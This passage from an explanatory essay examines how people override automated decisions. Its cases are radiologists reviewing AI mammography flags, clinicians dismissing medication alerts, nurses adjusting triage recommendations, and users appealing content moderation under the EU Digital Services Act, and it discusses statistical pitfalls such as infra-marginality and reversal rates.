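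The same reasoning applies to the screening panels. If panels require stronger suspicion to act on an AI flag than on a radiologist's, women recalled on AI flags will have cancer more often than those recalled on radiologists' flags. The rates of 22% and 3.4% fit this explanation. Dembrower and colleagues conclude that the panels relied differently on the AI than on fellow radiologists, which may reduce the AI's benefit to screening programs.

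Other evidence suggests that radiologists are hard to persuade. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. Of 65 radiologists surveyed for *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, about half trusted the AI when it agreed with them, and 3% trusted it when it disagreed.

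But the outcome test has a serious weakness, known as infra-marginality. The panel's bar is the chance of cancer in the least suspicious woman it recalls, while the test uses the average over all the women it recalls. Averages can differ even when the bar is the same. Suppose a panel recalls every woman whose chance of cancer is at least 2%, whoever flagged her:

| | Women below the bar | Women above the bar | Share recalled | Cancer among recalled |
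|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flagged by the AI | 950, each with a 0.5% chance | 50, each with a 22% chance | 5% | 22% |
| 1,000 flagged by one radiologist | 860, each with a 0.5% chance | 140, each with a 3.4% chance | 14% | 3.4% |

These invented numbers are plausible, and they nearly reproduce the trial's results without assuming that radiologists distrust the AI. The AI flags that two radiologists passed over could be mostly obvious false alarms, plus a few clear cancers that both overlooked, while a lone radiologist's flags could be mostly borderline cases. The trial's researchers acknowledge that the AI may have picked up subtler signs, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

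The outcome test can even indicate bias in the wrong direction. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) gives an invented example in which police search drivers in one group if the chance of guilt is at least 25%, and drivers in another if it is at least 30%. Searches of the first group still find something more often, because the guilty drivers in that group are easier to recognise. Anyone applying the outcome test would wrongly conclude that officers needed less evidence to search the second group.

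*Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) describes an alternative that estimates the threshold itself. It fits a statistical model to find which combination of thresholds and risk distributions would produce the observed search rates and success rates. The estimate depends on whether the model describes the distribution of risk correctly.

### What later cancers would add

The panels sent home 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged and 1,595 whom only one radiologist had flagged. Nobody tested these women further at the time, so their outcomes are missing, as they are for jailed defendants. But a cancer a panel missed will often cause symptoms or show up at the next screening. Diagnostic Imaging describes a 55-year-old woman whom the AI flagged and the radiologists did not recall. Doctors later found an invasive cancer that had spread to a lymph node.

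Cancers diagnosed later among the 1,800 dismissed women could prove that the panels applied a higher threshold to the AI's flags. Among women recalled on one radiologist's flag, 3.4% had cancer, so at least some of them had a chance of 3.4% or less. If more than 3.4% of the dismissed women turned out to have had cancer, some of them must have been at greater risk than some women recalled on a radiologist's flag. That would take about 62 cancers, a lot compared with the roughly 235 found in the whole trial. A smaller number would still show how many cancers the panels missed, but not whether they used different thresholds.

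Follow-up also has limits, because some cancers found later will have started after the screening, and others may have been invisible even to a careful reader. An auditor would need experts to re-examine the original mammograms.

Not all studies track these outcomes. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, which used a similar panel, counted a woman as free of cancer if the panel recommended no further tests. MASAI, a randomized trial with 105,915 women, measured cancers that appeared between screenings and found fewer with AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). This is good evidence about AI screening as a whole, but it doesn't show what happened to women whose AI flags a panel dismissed.

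### Experiments with wrong AI readings

Researchers can avoid waiting for a diagnosis by running experiments on scans whose true diagnosis they already know. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such experiment, published in July 2026 by Adnan Taib and colleagues at the University of Nottingham, in which ten readers assessed 60 mammograms. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked a healthy area in another 14. The readers first assessed the cases without the AI's marks, then assessed them again with the marks six weeks later.

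When the AI had missed a cancer, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers also searched those images slightly less when they had the AI. When the AI had wrongly marked a healthy woman's mammogram, readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the AI, up from 21% without it. The AI displayed a score beside each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers about a spot that would otherwise have led them to recall the woman. Readers might also have remembered some cases, since the unaided round always came first.

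The typical reader wrongly recalled about 60% of the women with false flags, so Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, is too generous in taking the second result to mean that readers handle false flags well.

An earlier experiment, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found the same shift towards clearing mammograms when the AI's readings were a mix of right and wrong. In a set of examinations where half showed cancer, radiologists flagged 59% when reading alone and 46% when reading with AI. With AI help, they wrongly flagged far fewer healthy women, but the share of cancers they caught also fell, from 84% to 78%.

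False flags had the opposite effect on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Each read 20 scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans had a false AI flag. On those scans, the three least experienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the AI and 9 times without it. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without the AI.

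The design may have encouraged this deference. Readers first saw five examples in which the AI was right, and then had to look at the AI's marks before the scan itself. Experienced readers can defer to the AI too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment with 27 radiologists in which very experienced readers' accuracy on mammograms fell from 82% to 46% when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

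Two readers in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI flag for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. An override log would record such a flag as upheld. Legal pressure could also have contributed to the fall in rejected flags at the hospitals in the lung-clot study, without any change in what radiologists believed.

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested directly whether radiologists treat AI flags differently from human ones. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The study randomized whether the first reading came from an AI or a colleague, and whether the reviewer knew which. The AI and the colleagues read cases from the same pool, so the comparison is much fairer than in ScreenTrustCAD.

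Reviewers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong AI reading as a wrong human one, mostly by removing false flags. They also dismissed 13 correct flags, all of them from the AI according to the study's abstract. Distrust of the AI may not fully explain the difference, since its mistakes could have been easier to recognise. Reviewers corrected 63% of its false flags on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign lumps.

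Over all 1,760 readings (one per breast), the reviewers overturned 206 flags and 75 clearances, a net shift of −7.4%. But the first readers had wrongly flagged 394 healthy breasts and missed 52 with cancer, so the warranted shift was −19.4%. The excess shift was therefore +12%. Although most of the reviewers' overrides removed flags, they still left too many in place. A screening program may accept some surplus flags to avoid missing cancers, but not all of the surplus came from the first readers. In 55 readings, the reviewers flagged a healthy breast that the first reader had cleared.

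## Clinicians who dismiss medication alerts

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, decision-support software compares the order with the patient's record. If the drug could interact with another the patient takes, an alert interrupts the doctor. It describes the possible harm and often recommends monitoring the patient, changing a dose or stopping a drug, according to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*. Other alerts warn about allergies, doses, duplicate prescriptions, and drugs that are risky for older people or patients with poor kidney function. The doctor can change the order, or override the alert and prescribe the drug anyway.

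Most medication alert software applies fixed rules and is not modern AI. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) examines Meona, a rule-based system that many German hospitals use. One of its rules triggers an alert for certain drugs whenever a patient's kidney function is below a set level. The rule ignores the dose, so a doctor who has already lowered the dose for that reason still gets the alert.

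### Overrides that can go only one way

Radiologists in the lung-clot study could override the AI in both directions, but clinicians can override medication software only when it issues a warning. If the software finds nothing wrong with an order, it shows no alert. A doctor who thinks such an order is dangerous will cancel it or never place it, and the override log won't record that the doctor was stricter than the software.

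Review of medication alerts is one-sided, so every override is permissive and the net shift can't be positive, however cautious the clinicians are. The software's design makes this review one-sided, whereas in content moderation the cause is who appeals.

The term "permissive" fits only overrides of alerts that warn against a drug, but a few alerts recommend treatment. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined one that prompts primary care doctors to treat high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, and those overrides meant less medication, at least for the moment. An auditor who pools the two kinds of alert combines overrides that lead to more medication with overrides that lead to less.

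### How often clinicians override alerts

Clinicians overrode between 55% and 98% of drug-interaction alerts in the studies that Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues (2022) reviewed in *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The largest, *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019), covers 3.1 million alerts at ten American healthcare organisations. Clinicians overrode 91% of them, and rates at individual sites ranged from 65% to 95%.

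Two recent reviews pooled many studies and reached different average override rates for drug-drug interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) reports 90% (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports 79.8% (interval 73.0% to 86.7%). These intervals describe uncertainty about the average, so a single hospital's rate can easily fall outside them. In the 2024 review, nearly all the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance.

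Some of those differences come from the software. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that, at one hospital, mandatory-level alerts stopped a prescription 97% of the time, warnings 54% and reminders 1%. The more forceful alerts may also have concerned more serious problems, so their form may not explain the whole difference. Villa Zapata and colleagues add that studies may define overrides differently and that hospitals disagree about which interactions matter. A high override rate can therefore result from careless clinicians, bad alerts or messages that are easy to dismiss.

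### Whether the overrides were right

To find out whether overrides were justified, researchers usually give a sample of them to pharmacists or doctors, who read the patients' charts and apply criteria based on guidelines. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of overrides, many of which had done this. The ranges are very wide:

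| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83% to 100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% to 98% |
| Dose | 44% to 89% |
| Drug interaction | 0% to 84% |
| Kidney function | 12% to 88% |
| Patient's age | 14% to 57% |

These figures come from the review's study-by-study results. The abstract gives a minimum of 63.4% for allergy alerts and a maximum of 95% for interactions, but in those results both numbers are override rates.

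The 0% for interactions is much less alarming than it looks, because it comes from an intensive care study with only 15 overridden interaction alerts, by Villa Zapata and colleagues' count. The disagreement between two larger outpatient studies is harder to dismiss. Both covered 2009 to 2011, and they had several researchers in common, yet 12% of interaction overrides were judged appropriate in one, compared with 68% of 496 overrides in the other, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* The doctors are unlikely to have differed that much, so the choice of alerts or the criteria for judging them probably explains much of the gap.

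Reviewers within a study tend to agree closely. Poly and colleagues report values from 0.79 to 0.97, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But reviewers who apply the same criteria can agree even if the criteria are poor. The reviews are also not blind, because reviewers know that an alert appeared and that the clinician rejected it, and they often start from the reason the clinician gave.

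There is some evidence that overrides judged inappropriate are riskier for patients. In one intensive care study in the review, there were 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. However, reviewers who can see what happened to a patient may be quicker to call the override a mistake, and classifying an event as "potential" is itself a judgment. Even at face value, the figures mean that most inappropriate overrides did no visible harm. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues examined measured clinical outcomes.

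More recent work hasn't narrowed the range. O'Sullivan and colleagues found studies in which anywhere from 3.2% to over 90% of interaction overrides were inappropriate. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* is at the low end. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of alerts about very severe interactions, and pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Many of the alerts were unhelpful, such as warnings about two blood thinners that were prescribed within 14 days of each other but never taken together. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, a study in Jeddah, found that clinicians were most likely to respond appropriately to allergy alerts, which fits the pattern in the older studies.

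### What the accepted alerts hide

Suppose a hospital's software produces 1,000 alerts, clinicians override 900 of them, and reviewers judge 80% of the overrides appropriate. The other 180 overrides are harmful or doubtful. The 80% score doesn't show that the clinicians used good judgment. If 80% of all the alerts were unnecessary, clinicians who dismissed 900 at random without reading them would also score about 80%.

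Whether the clinicians showed any skill depends on the 100 alerts they accepted, which a study of overrides doesn't examine. Some of these may have led to needless changes, such as replacing a drug that worked because of an interaction that posed no danger to that patient. Three possibilities, counting only the orders with alerts:

| Needless changes among the 100 accepted alerts | Alerts that deserved a change | Share of those that clinicians accepted | Excess shift |
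|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 280 | 36% | −18% |
| 80 | 200 | 10% | −10% |
| 100 | 180 | 0% | −8% |

In the middle row, clinicians accepted 10% of the alerts that warranted a change and 10% of those that didn't, so they did no better than chance. All three rows show a permissive bias, because the 180 wrongful overrides exceed the largest possible number of needless changes.

A high override rate doesn't always mean that prescribers dismiss too many alerts. At the rates in the study of very severe interactions, prescribers would override 882 of 1,000 alerts, and pharmacists would object to about 28 of those overrides. Prescribers would accept the other 118 alerts. If more than 28 of those acceptances were needless, the prescribers were too cautious on balance.

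Needless changes are probably common. The publisher Pharmaceutical Press cites an American analysis of 279,476 prescriptions that triggered an alert, which estimated that the alerts had probably prevented 402 adverse drug effects. If clinicians accepted a tenth of those alerts, they accepted about 70 for each adverse effect prevented. The other 69 changes may still have been sensible precautions, but an accepted alert isn't automatically a success. There is also little evidence that interaction alerts help patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* searched for controlled studies from 1990 to the end of 2024 and included only eight.

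### Orders without an alert

Most orders never trigger an alert. At the hospital in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 92,272 drug orders produced 7,098 interaction alerts, or about 12 orders without an alert for each order with one. At that rate, the 1,000 alerts in the example would come with about 12,000 other orders. If 1% of those needed a change that nobody made, there would be 120 dangerous orders in addition to the 180 wrongful dismissals, and those 120 would not appear in the override log.

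Bauer and colleagues examined both the alerts and the problems that had no alert. Two pharmacists independently checked 647 alerts for 160 patients at Erlangen University Hospital, whether or not a doctor had overridden them. The sample covered every alert that the software classed as severe and every duplicate-prescription alert. The pharmacists found that 112 alerts were wrong or poorly supported by evidence. Another 430 were correct in general but irrelevant to the patient, such as a warning that two drugs together can raise potassium, shown for a patient whose potassium was normal. The remaining 105 were relevant to the patient.

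By that standard, a doctor who judged every alert perfectly would have overridden 84% of them. That is close to the average override rates in the reviews, so the high rates may be mostly warranted. But these figures come from one hospital with its own settings, and the pharmacists checked the alerts after doctors had had a chance to act on some of the pop-up warnings. Doctors could also override about 84% of alerts and still dismiss some they should have followed.

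Ward pharmacists at the same hospital made 244 recommendations to change patients' treatment, and 158 of them did not start from an alert. About half of the 158 concerned the choice of drug, including cases where a patient clearly needed a drug that nobody had prescribed. Doctors accepted 92% of the pharmacists' recommendations, with no significant difference between those that started from an alert and those that didn't. Doctors who dismiss most alerts are evidently willing to take advice once someone has filtered out what is irrelevant, though it probably also helps that a colleague delivers it in person.

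### Alert fatigue

The usual explanation for wrongful overrides is alert fatigue. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition of it as a doctor's declining response to a type of alert after repeated exposure. Fatigue can begin with justified overrides, since a doctor who reads every alert will dismiss most of them if most are irrelevant. After hundreds of dismissals, the doctor may stop reading the alerts, and overriding becomes what *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* calls a form of automatism. The doctor then also dismisses the alerts that could have prevented harm.

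An override log barely distinguishes a doctor who judges alerts well from one who dismisses them unread. Suppose 850 of 1,000 alerts are unnecessary. A doctor with perfect judgment would override 85% of the alerts, while a doctor who read none of them would override 100%, including the 150 that mattered.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews for a way to measure alert fatigue. Only one review had an operational definition, with explicit criteria for deciding whether fatigue was present, and it used the number of alerts, which is a possible cause of fatigue rather than fatigue itself. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences.

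The rate of appropriate responses is a better measure than the number of alerts or overrides, but it understates alert fatigue when most alerts are irrelevant. Suppose 850 of 1,000 alerts are unnecessary. A doctor who dismisses every alert without reading it still responds appropriately to those 850, so the overall rate falls only from 100% to 85%, while the rate for the 150 alerts that matter falls from 100% to zero. An auditor should calculate separate rates for necessary and unnecessary alerts.

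Ray and colleagues also suggest comparing types of alert. A fatigued clinician should dismiss all types at similar rates, while one who misjudges a particular danger should wrongly dismiss some types more often than others. They apply this test to the outpatient study that found only 12% of interaction overrides appropriate. Clinicians there overrode interaction alerts less often than several other types, so Ray and colleagues think misjudgment or poor design may explain the overrides better than fatigue does.

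Poly and colleagues report other figures from that study that look more like fatigue. Clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of kidney alerts, but the reviewers approved of 92% of the allergy overrides and only 12% of the kidney ones. Clinicians seem to have treated the two types alike when they should have treated them very differently. But they overrode only 29% of duplicate-drug alerts, so they weren't dismissing every alert by reflex.

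Trends over time are no more conclusive. According to the review of allergy checking, the override rate for allergy alerts at two large American medical centers rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Fatigue could explain the rise, but so could a growing number of irrelevant alerts. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites research in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit. But patients who trigger many alerts also tend to take many drugs, and their doctors may have fewer alternatives.

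Some alerts don't seem to wear clinicians out. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* followed alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them process these drugs slowly. Clinicians overrode 40% of the alerts in both 2020 and 2024, with slightly lower rates in between. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such painkillers before, and the study's figures imply a rate of about 4% for everyone else. Clinicians who dismissed alerts out of habit wouldn't have made that distinction. Prior use is a reason to override an alert, though it doesn't prove that the drug is safe.

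### Reasons chosen from a menu

Override logs often include a reason that the clinician picked from a menu, but these reasons are weak evidence of motive. Wright and colleagues list several purposes for collecting them, including making clinicians justify themselves and having a record in case of a malpractice claim. Clinicians therefore have an incentive to choose a reason that sounds responsible.

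The menu of override reasons also limits what clinicians can say. The ten American organisations had 177 different options in total, ranging from 3 at one site to 100 at another. "Will monitor or take precautions" was the most common category, at 40% of recorded reasons, although only half of the sites offered it. One site supplied two thirds of the recorded reasons because it was large and required clinicians to give a reason, so the overall ranking of motives depends heavily on that site's 16 options.

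Some of the recorded reasons can't be true explanations. For about 85,000 overrides, clinicians chose options unrelated to drug interactions, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant", which appeared because many sites used one menu for every type of alert. Wright and colleagues suspect that users often pick the first option or a random one to get past the screen. They cite earlier studies in which users who had to type a reason often entered a space or random characters.

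A clinician's sincere reason for overriding an alert may not match what happens next. In most systems, choosing "will monitor" doesn't order a blood test or a heart tracing, so the clinician must order these separately and may forget. Reviewers who accept the code without checking for the test will count the override as appropriate even if no monitoring took place. Poly and colleagues describe a patient who developed a rash after a clinician overrode an alert about the antibiotic vancomycin on the grounds that the patient had tolerated it before.

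Free text can be more revealing, when clinicians write it. In the study by Slight and colleagues, they chose "other" for 98 overrides but explained only 18 of them. The menu for the blood-pressure alert had options such as "will review chart" and "will discuss with patient", but only "other" covered some of the reasons doctors gave in their own words. Some wrote that they disagreed with the recommendation, that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug, that another doctor was responsible or that the alert disrupted their work.

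### A tool that nurses can override in both directions

Emergency departments use a different kind of decision support, which gives a recommendation for every patient. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes a machine-learning tool that estimates each patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or hospital admission. The tool then recommends a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, which the nurse can accept or change.

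A nurse who changes a 3 to a 2 is being more cautious than the tool, and one who changes it to a 4 is being less cautious. Both changes leave a record, so an auditor can compare the two directions, allowing for the fact that patients at level 1 can only move down in urgency and those at level 5 can only move up. The auditor can also check whether patients whom nurses moved down later needed intensive care or surgery. Patients moved up are harder to judge because faster treatment, like closer probation supervision, may have prevented the bad outcome.

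## Users who appeal content moderation decisions

Social media platforms check posts against their own rules and the law, and remove or hide those that break them. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale*, examined 439 million of these decisions that eight large platforms reported in Europe over four months in 2023 and 2024, and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority automatically. Some of the software they use is simple and some is modern AI. Facebook limits how fast an account can post, matches new posts against copies of banned material, and uses AI to judge posts unlike any it has handled before, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

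In most of the earlier cases, an organisation decided which outputs its staff would review. On a platform, users decide much of this by appealing. A successful appeal is an override if software made the first decision, and its direction is easy to see. Restoring a post is permissive, and removing one that the platform had left up is restrictive. The right decision is harder to determine. No later event, such as a sale or a diagnosis, shows whether a post broke a rule, so an auditor has to rely on someone else's judgment.

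### From the first decision to an outside ruling

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law from 2022, gives users a right to appeal. The text that the Council of the EU published sets rules for each step:

1. First decision: software or a moderator removes a post, restricts it or leaves it up. A platform that restricts a post must send the author a statement of reasons, which has to mention any use of automation. If someone reported the post as illegal, the platform must tell that person what it decided and how to contest it.
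2. Internal complaint: authors, and people who reported a post, have at least six months to complain to the platform for free. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. Qualified staff must supervise these rulings, and the platform may not make them by automation alone.
3. Outside dispute body: the user can take the case to an independent organisation that a national regulator has certified. The platform pays the fees if the user wins, and the user pays little or nothing either way. The platform must engage in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the ruling.

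Users can also go to court at any stage. Small companies don't have to offer internal complaints or take part in outside disputes.

Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that the ban on deciding complaints by automation alone doesn't require a person to look at every complaint. They note that the law's preamble requires human review of complaint-handling "systems", not of each complaint. They also think that sending every complaint to overworked moderators would lead to rubber-stamping. They would rather have experts review representative samples of decisions, and reserve individual human review for serious cases such as the loss of an account.

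Their reading is disputable because the article itself prohibits "decisions" on complaints that rest solely on automation. If they are right, though, some of the reversals in a platform's records may be cases where one automated system's output replaced another's, with only loose human supervision.

### Why most reversals restore something

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that by February 2026 users had appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, and the platforms had reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. The Commission doesn't split the total by direction, but most of the reversals were probably permissive, because it describes the appeals as challenges to decisions that affected users' own content or accounts.

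Users are likely to appeal removals more often than decisions to leave posts up. A platform tells the author when it removes a post, and the author may want it back. If the platform leaves a harmful post up, only people who reported it are told. Most posts that stay up never lead to a decision that anyone could contest. Review of medication alerts is one-sided because the software shows only warnings. With content moderation, the law allows appeals in both directions, but users might not make both kinds.

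Tumblr, a blogging platform, is an extreme case. Its owner, Automattic, published these figures for the first half of 2025, and Automattic later published the same kind of figures for the second half:

| Tumblr appeals | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By authors and account holders: approved | 3,255 | 3,488 |
| Rejected | 2,960 | 3,935 |
| Duplicates | 1,441 | 865 |
| By people who had reported content: approved | 0 | 1 |
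| Rejected | 2 | 8 |
| Invalid | 159 | 144 |

Over the year, Tumblr approved 6,743 appeals from users it had acted against and one from a person who wanted it to act. Only 11 appeals from people who wanted action were valid, and most of the rest were new reports sent through the wrong form. Approving all 11 would hardly have changed the imbalance, so the imbalance is almost no evidence of how strict or lenient the reviewers were.

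Facebook's reversals lean the same way for a different reason. In the first half of 2025, people in the EU who had reported posts appealed almost as often as people whose posts Facebook had removed, but they won much less often:

| Facebook appeals, January–June 2025 | Complaints | Reversals | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posts: authors | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 35% |
| Ordinary posts: people who reported them | 1,942,363 | 190,252 | 10% |
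| Legal grounds: authors | 10,141 | 4,133 | 41% |
| Legal grounds: people who reported the content | 6,296 | 2,687 | 43% |

About 81% of the reversals for ordinary posts were permissive. If people who reported posts had won appeals as often as authors did, the share would have been 54%.

Many of these people may have reported posts that they disliked but that broke no rule. Facebook's reviewers may also need more convincing to remove a post than to restore one. The success rates can't show which is true because one group of cases may be weaker than the other, the same problem that affects the outcome test in breast screening.

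In appeals on legal grounds, such as copyright, defamation or privacy, the two sides won at nearly the same rate. This fits the first explanation better, because a person who reports a post as illegal has to explain why, which probably discourages weak complaints. But there were far fewer of these appeals, and judging defamation is a different task from applying Facebook's rules on nudity.

Appeals about advertising were more lopsided. Facebook removed only 803 ads and other business posts after 306,193 complaints from people who had reported them. Advertisers who appealed removals on Facebook and Instagram won 23% of the time. Meta earns money from ads, so it has a reason to leave them up, though people may also report ads just because they find them annoying.

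### A reversal rate is not an error rate

The share of appeals that succeed is not necessarily the share of decisions that were wrong. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post about the second half of 2025, calculates that large platforms reversed their decisions, wholly or partly, in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints, and treats this as close to a self-reported error rate. But the rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online retailer SHEIN, which is unlikely to get more than nine in ten of its decisions wrong.

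Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts. The authors of 20,000 appeal, and reviewers reverse 8,000 of the removals. The reversal rate is 40%. Even if the reviewers ruled correctly on every appeal, nobody has checked the other 980,000 removals:

| Wrong removals among the 980,000 without an appeal | Wrong removals in total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 17,800 | 1.8% |
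| 10% | 106,000 | 10.6% |
| 40% | 400,000 | 40% |
| All | 988,000 | 98.8% |

Wrong removals are probably not equally common among appealed and unappealed posts, so the reversal rate probably differs from the overall error rate. Authors know what they meant and often know the rules, so those with a good case should appeal more. But some people appeal every removal, and others never notice that a post is gone or don't think an appeal is worth the trouble.

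Facebook's figures show how much depends on who appeals:

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Appeals per 100 removals | Share of appeals reversed | Reversals per 100 removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 2.6 | 94% | 2.5 |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 21.4 | 12% | 2.5 |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 13.7 | 55% | 7.6 |
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 3.6 | 27% | 1.0 |

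Going by the reversal rate, Facebook's cybersecurity removals look about eight times as bad as its hate speech removals. Yet appeals reversed the same share of removals in both categories. Few people contested a cybersecurity removal, and nearly all of them won, while many people contested a hate speech removal and most of them lost. (Some of these appeals concern posts that Facebook removed before January 2025, so the figures per 100 removals are approximate.)

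Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated decisions that it later reverses. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together, but for Facebook posts alone it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The software may make more mistakes in Maltese, or Maltese speakers may appeal more often. Meta calls the rate only a rough indicator, because posts can be restored for reasons other than error and some wrongly removed posts are never restored.

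Estimating the error rate requires checking decisions that nobody appealed. Meta has done this worldwide, and its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts mistakes at about one in ten removals. If the same was true of Facebook in the EU earlier that year, the company wrongly removed about 2.4 million posts there. The 35% reversal rate among appealed removals would then be more than three times the error rate, while the 3.3% of all removals that were reversed on appeal would account for only about a third of the errors.

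To work out the warranted shift, an auditor also needs to know how many posts should have come down but didn't. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects what platforms reported about their automated systems for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported 96% precision, meaning that 96 of every 100 posts its systems removed broke the rules. It reported 52% recall, meaning that the systems caught about half of the posts that broke the rules.

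If those 96 correct removals are 52% of all violations, the systems missed about 89 others, compared with 4 wrong removals. Correcting these errors would mean removing far more posts than it restored. Appeals on Facebook had the opposite effect, with four posts restored for each one removed. On these figures, the decisions after appeal are too permissive, mainly because nobody successfully contests most of the missed violations. The result would be much the same even if reviewers ruled correctly on every appeal.

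This calculation is rough. Human moderators probably catch some of what the software misses, and the platforms can't all be measuring recall in the same way. YouTube reported recall of 0.15% for users' posts and 99.96% for ads. Facebook's precision of 96% also implies fewer wrong removals than Meta's worldwide estimate, but even if one in ten removals were wrong, misses would far outnumber wrong removals.

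### An outside body with the opposite lean

Appeals Centre Europe is one of the certified dispute bodies. It began with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, the "supreme court" for content that Meta created and funded, according to Tech Policy Press (2025). Its staff check whether a platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* gives these results for cases in which staff saw the post:

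| Share of decisions overturned | Reported hate speech left up | All posts left up | Posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 83% of 291 | 63% of 564 | 49% of 83 |
| Instagram | 74% of 565 | 71% of 770 | 47% of 167 |
| Facebook | 61% of 385 | 55% of 599 | 55% of 341 |
| YouTube | 58% of 192 | 53% of 227 | – |
| Total | 70% of 1,433 | 63% of 2,160 | 52% of 591 |

The Centre told platforms to take down 1,350 posts and restore 306, so 82% of these reversals were restrictive. In Facebook's own appeals, by contrast, 81% of reversals were permissive.

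In Facebook cases, the Centre's reviewers overturned 55% of decisions to leave a post up and 55% of decisions to remove one. More of the cases involved posts left up, so more of the reversals were restrictive. This result could arise even if the Centre's reviewers were no stricter than Facebook's. For Instagram and TikTok, the Centre overturned decisions to leave posts up at a higher rate than removals, which adds to the lean toward restriction.

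Campaign groups account for much of the difference in who appeals. Three organisations that work against hate speech, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the cases about posts left up, and the Centre ruled against the platform in 68% of them. The figures imply a rate of a little under 60% for everyone else's cases. These groups want to show that platforms overlook certain kinds of abuse, so they have reason to pick clear examples. In another 20 cases, a non-profit had reported racist comments about football players after a Champions League match, and the Centre ruled against Instagram every time.

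The 70% therefore shows that platforms left up at least a thousand reported posts that, in the Centre's view, broke the platforms' own rules, not that platforms mishandle 70% of hate speech reports. According to the Centre, most of the Slovak group's cases involved posts that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had never assessed. If no system or person assessed a post, there is no output to override, although the person who reported it can still complain under the law.

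Platforms also make the opposite mistake, removing posts that don't break their hate speech rules. The Centre reviewed 77 removals made under those rules and overturned 45% of them.

### Rulings on posts that nobody saw

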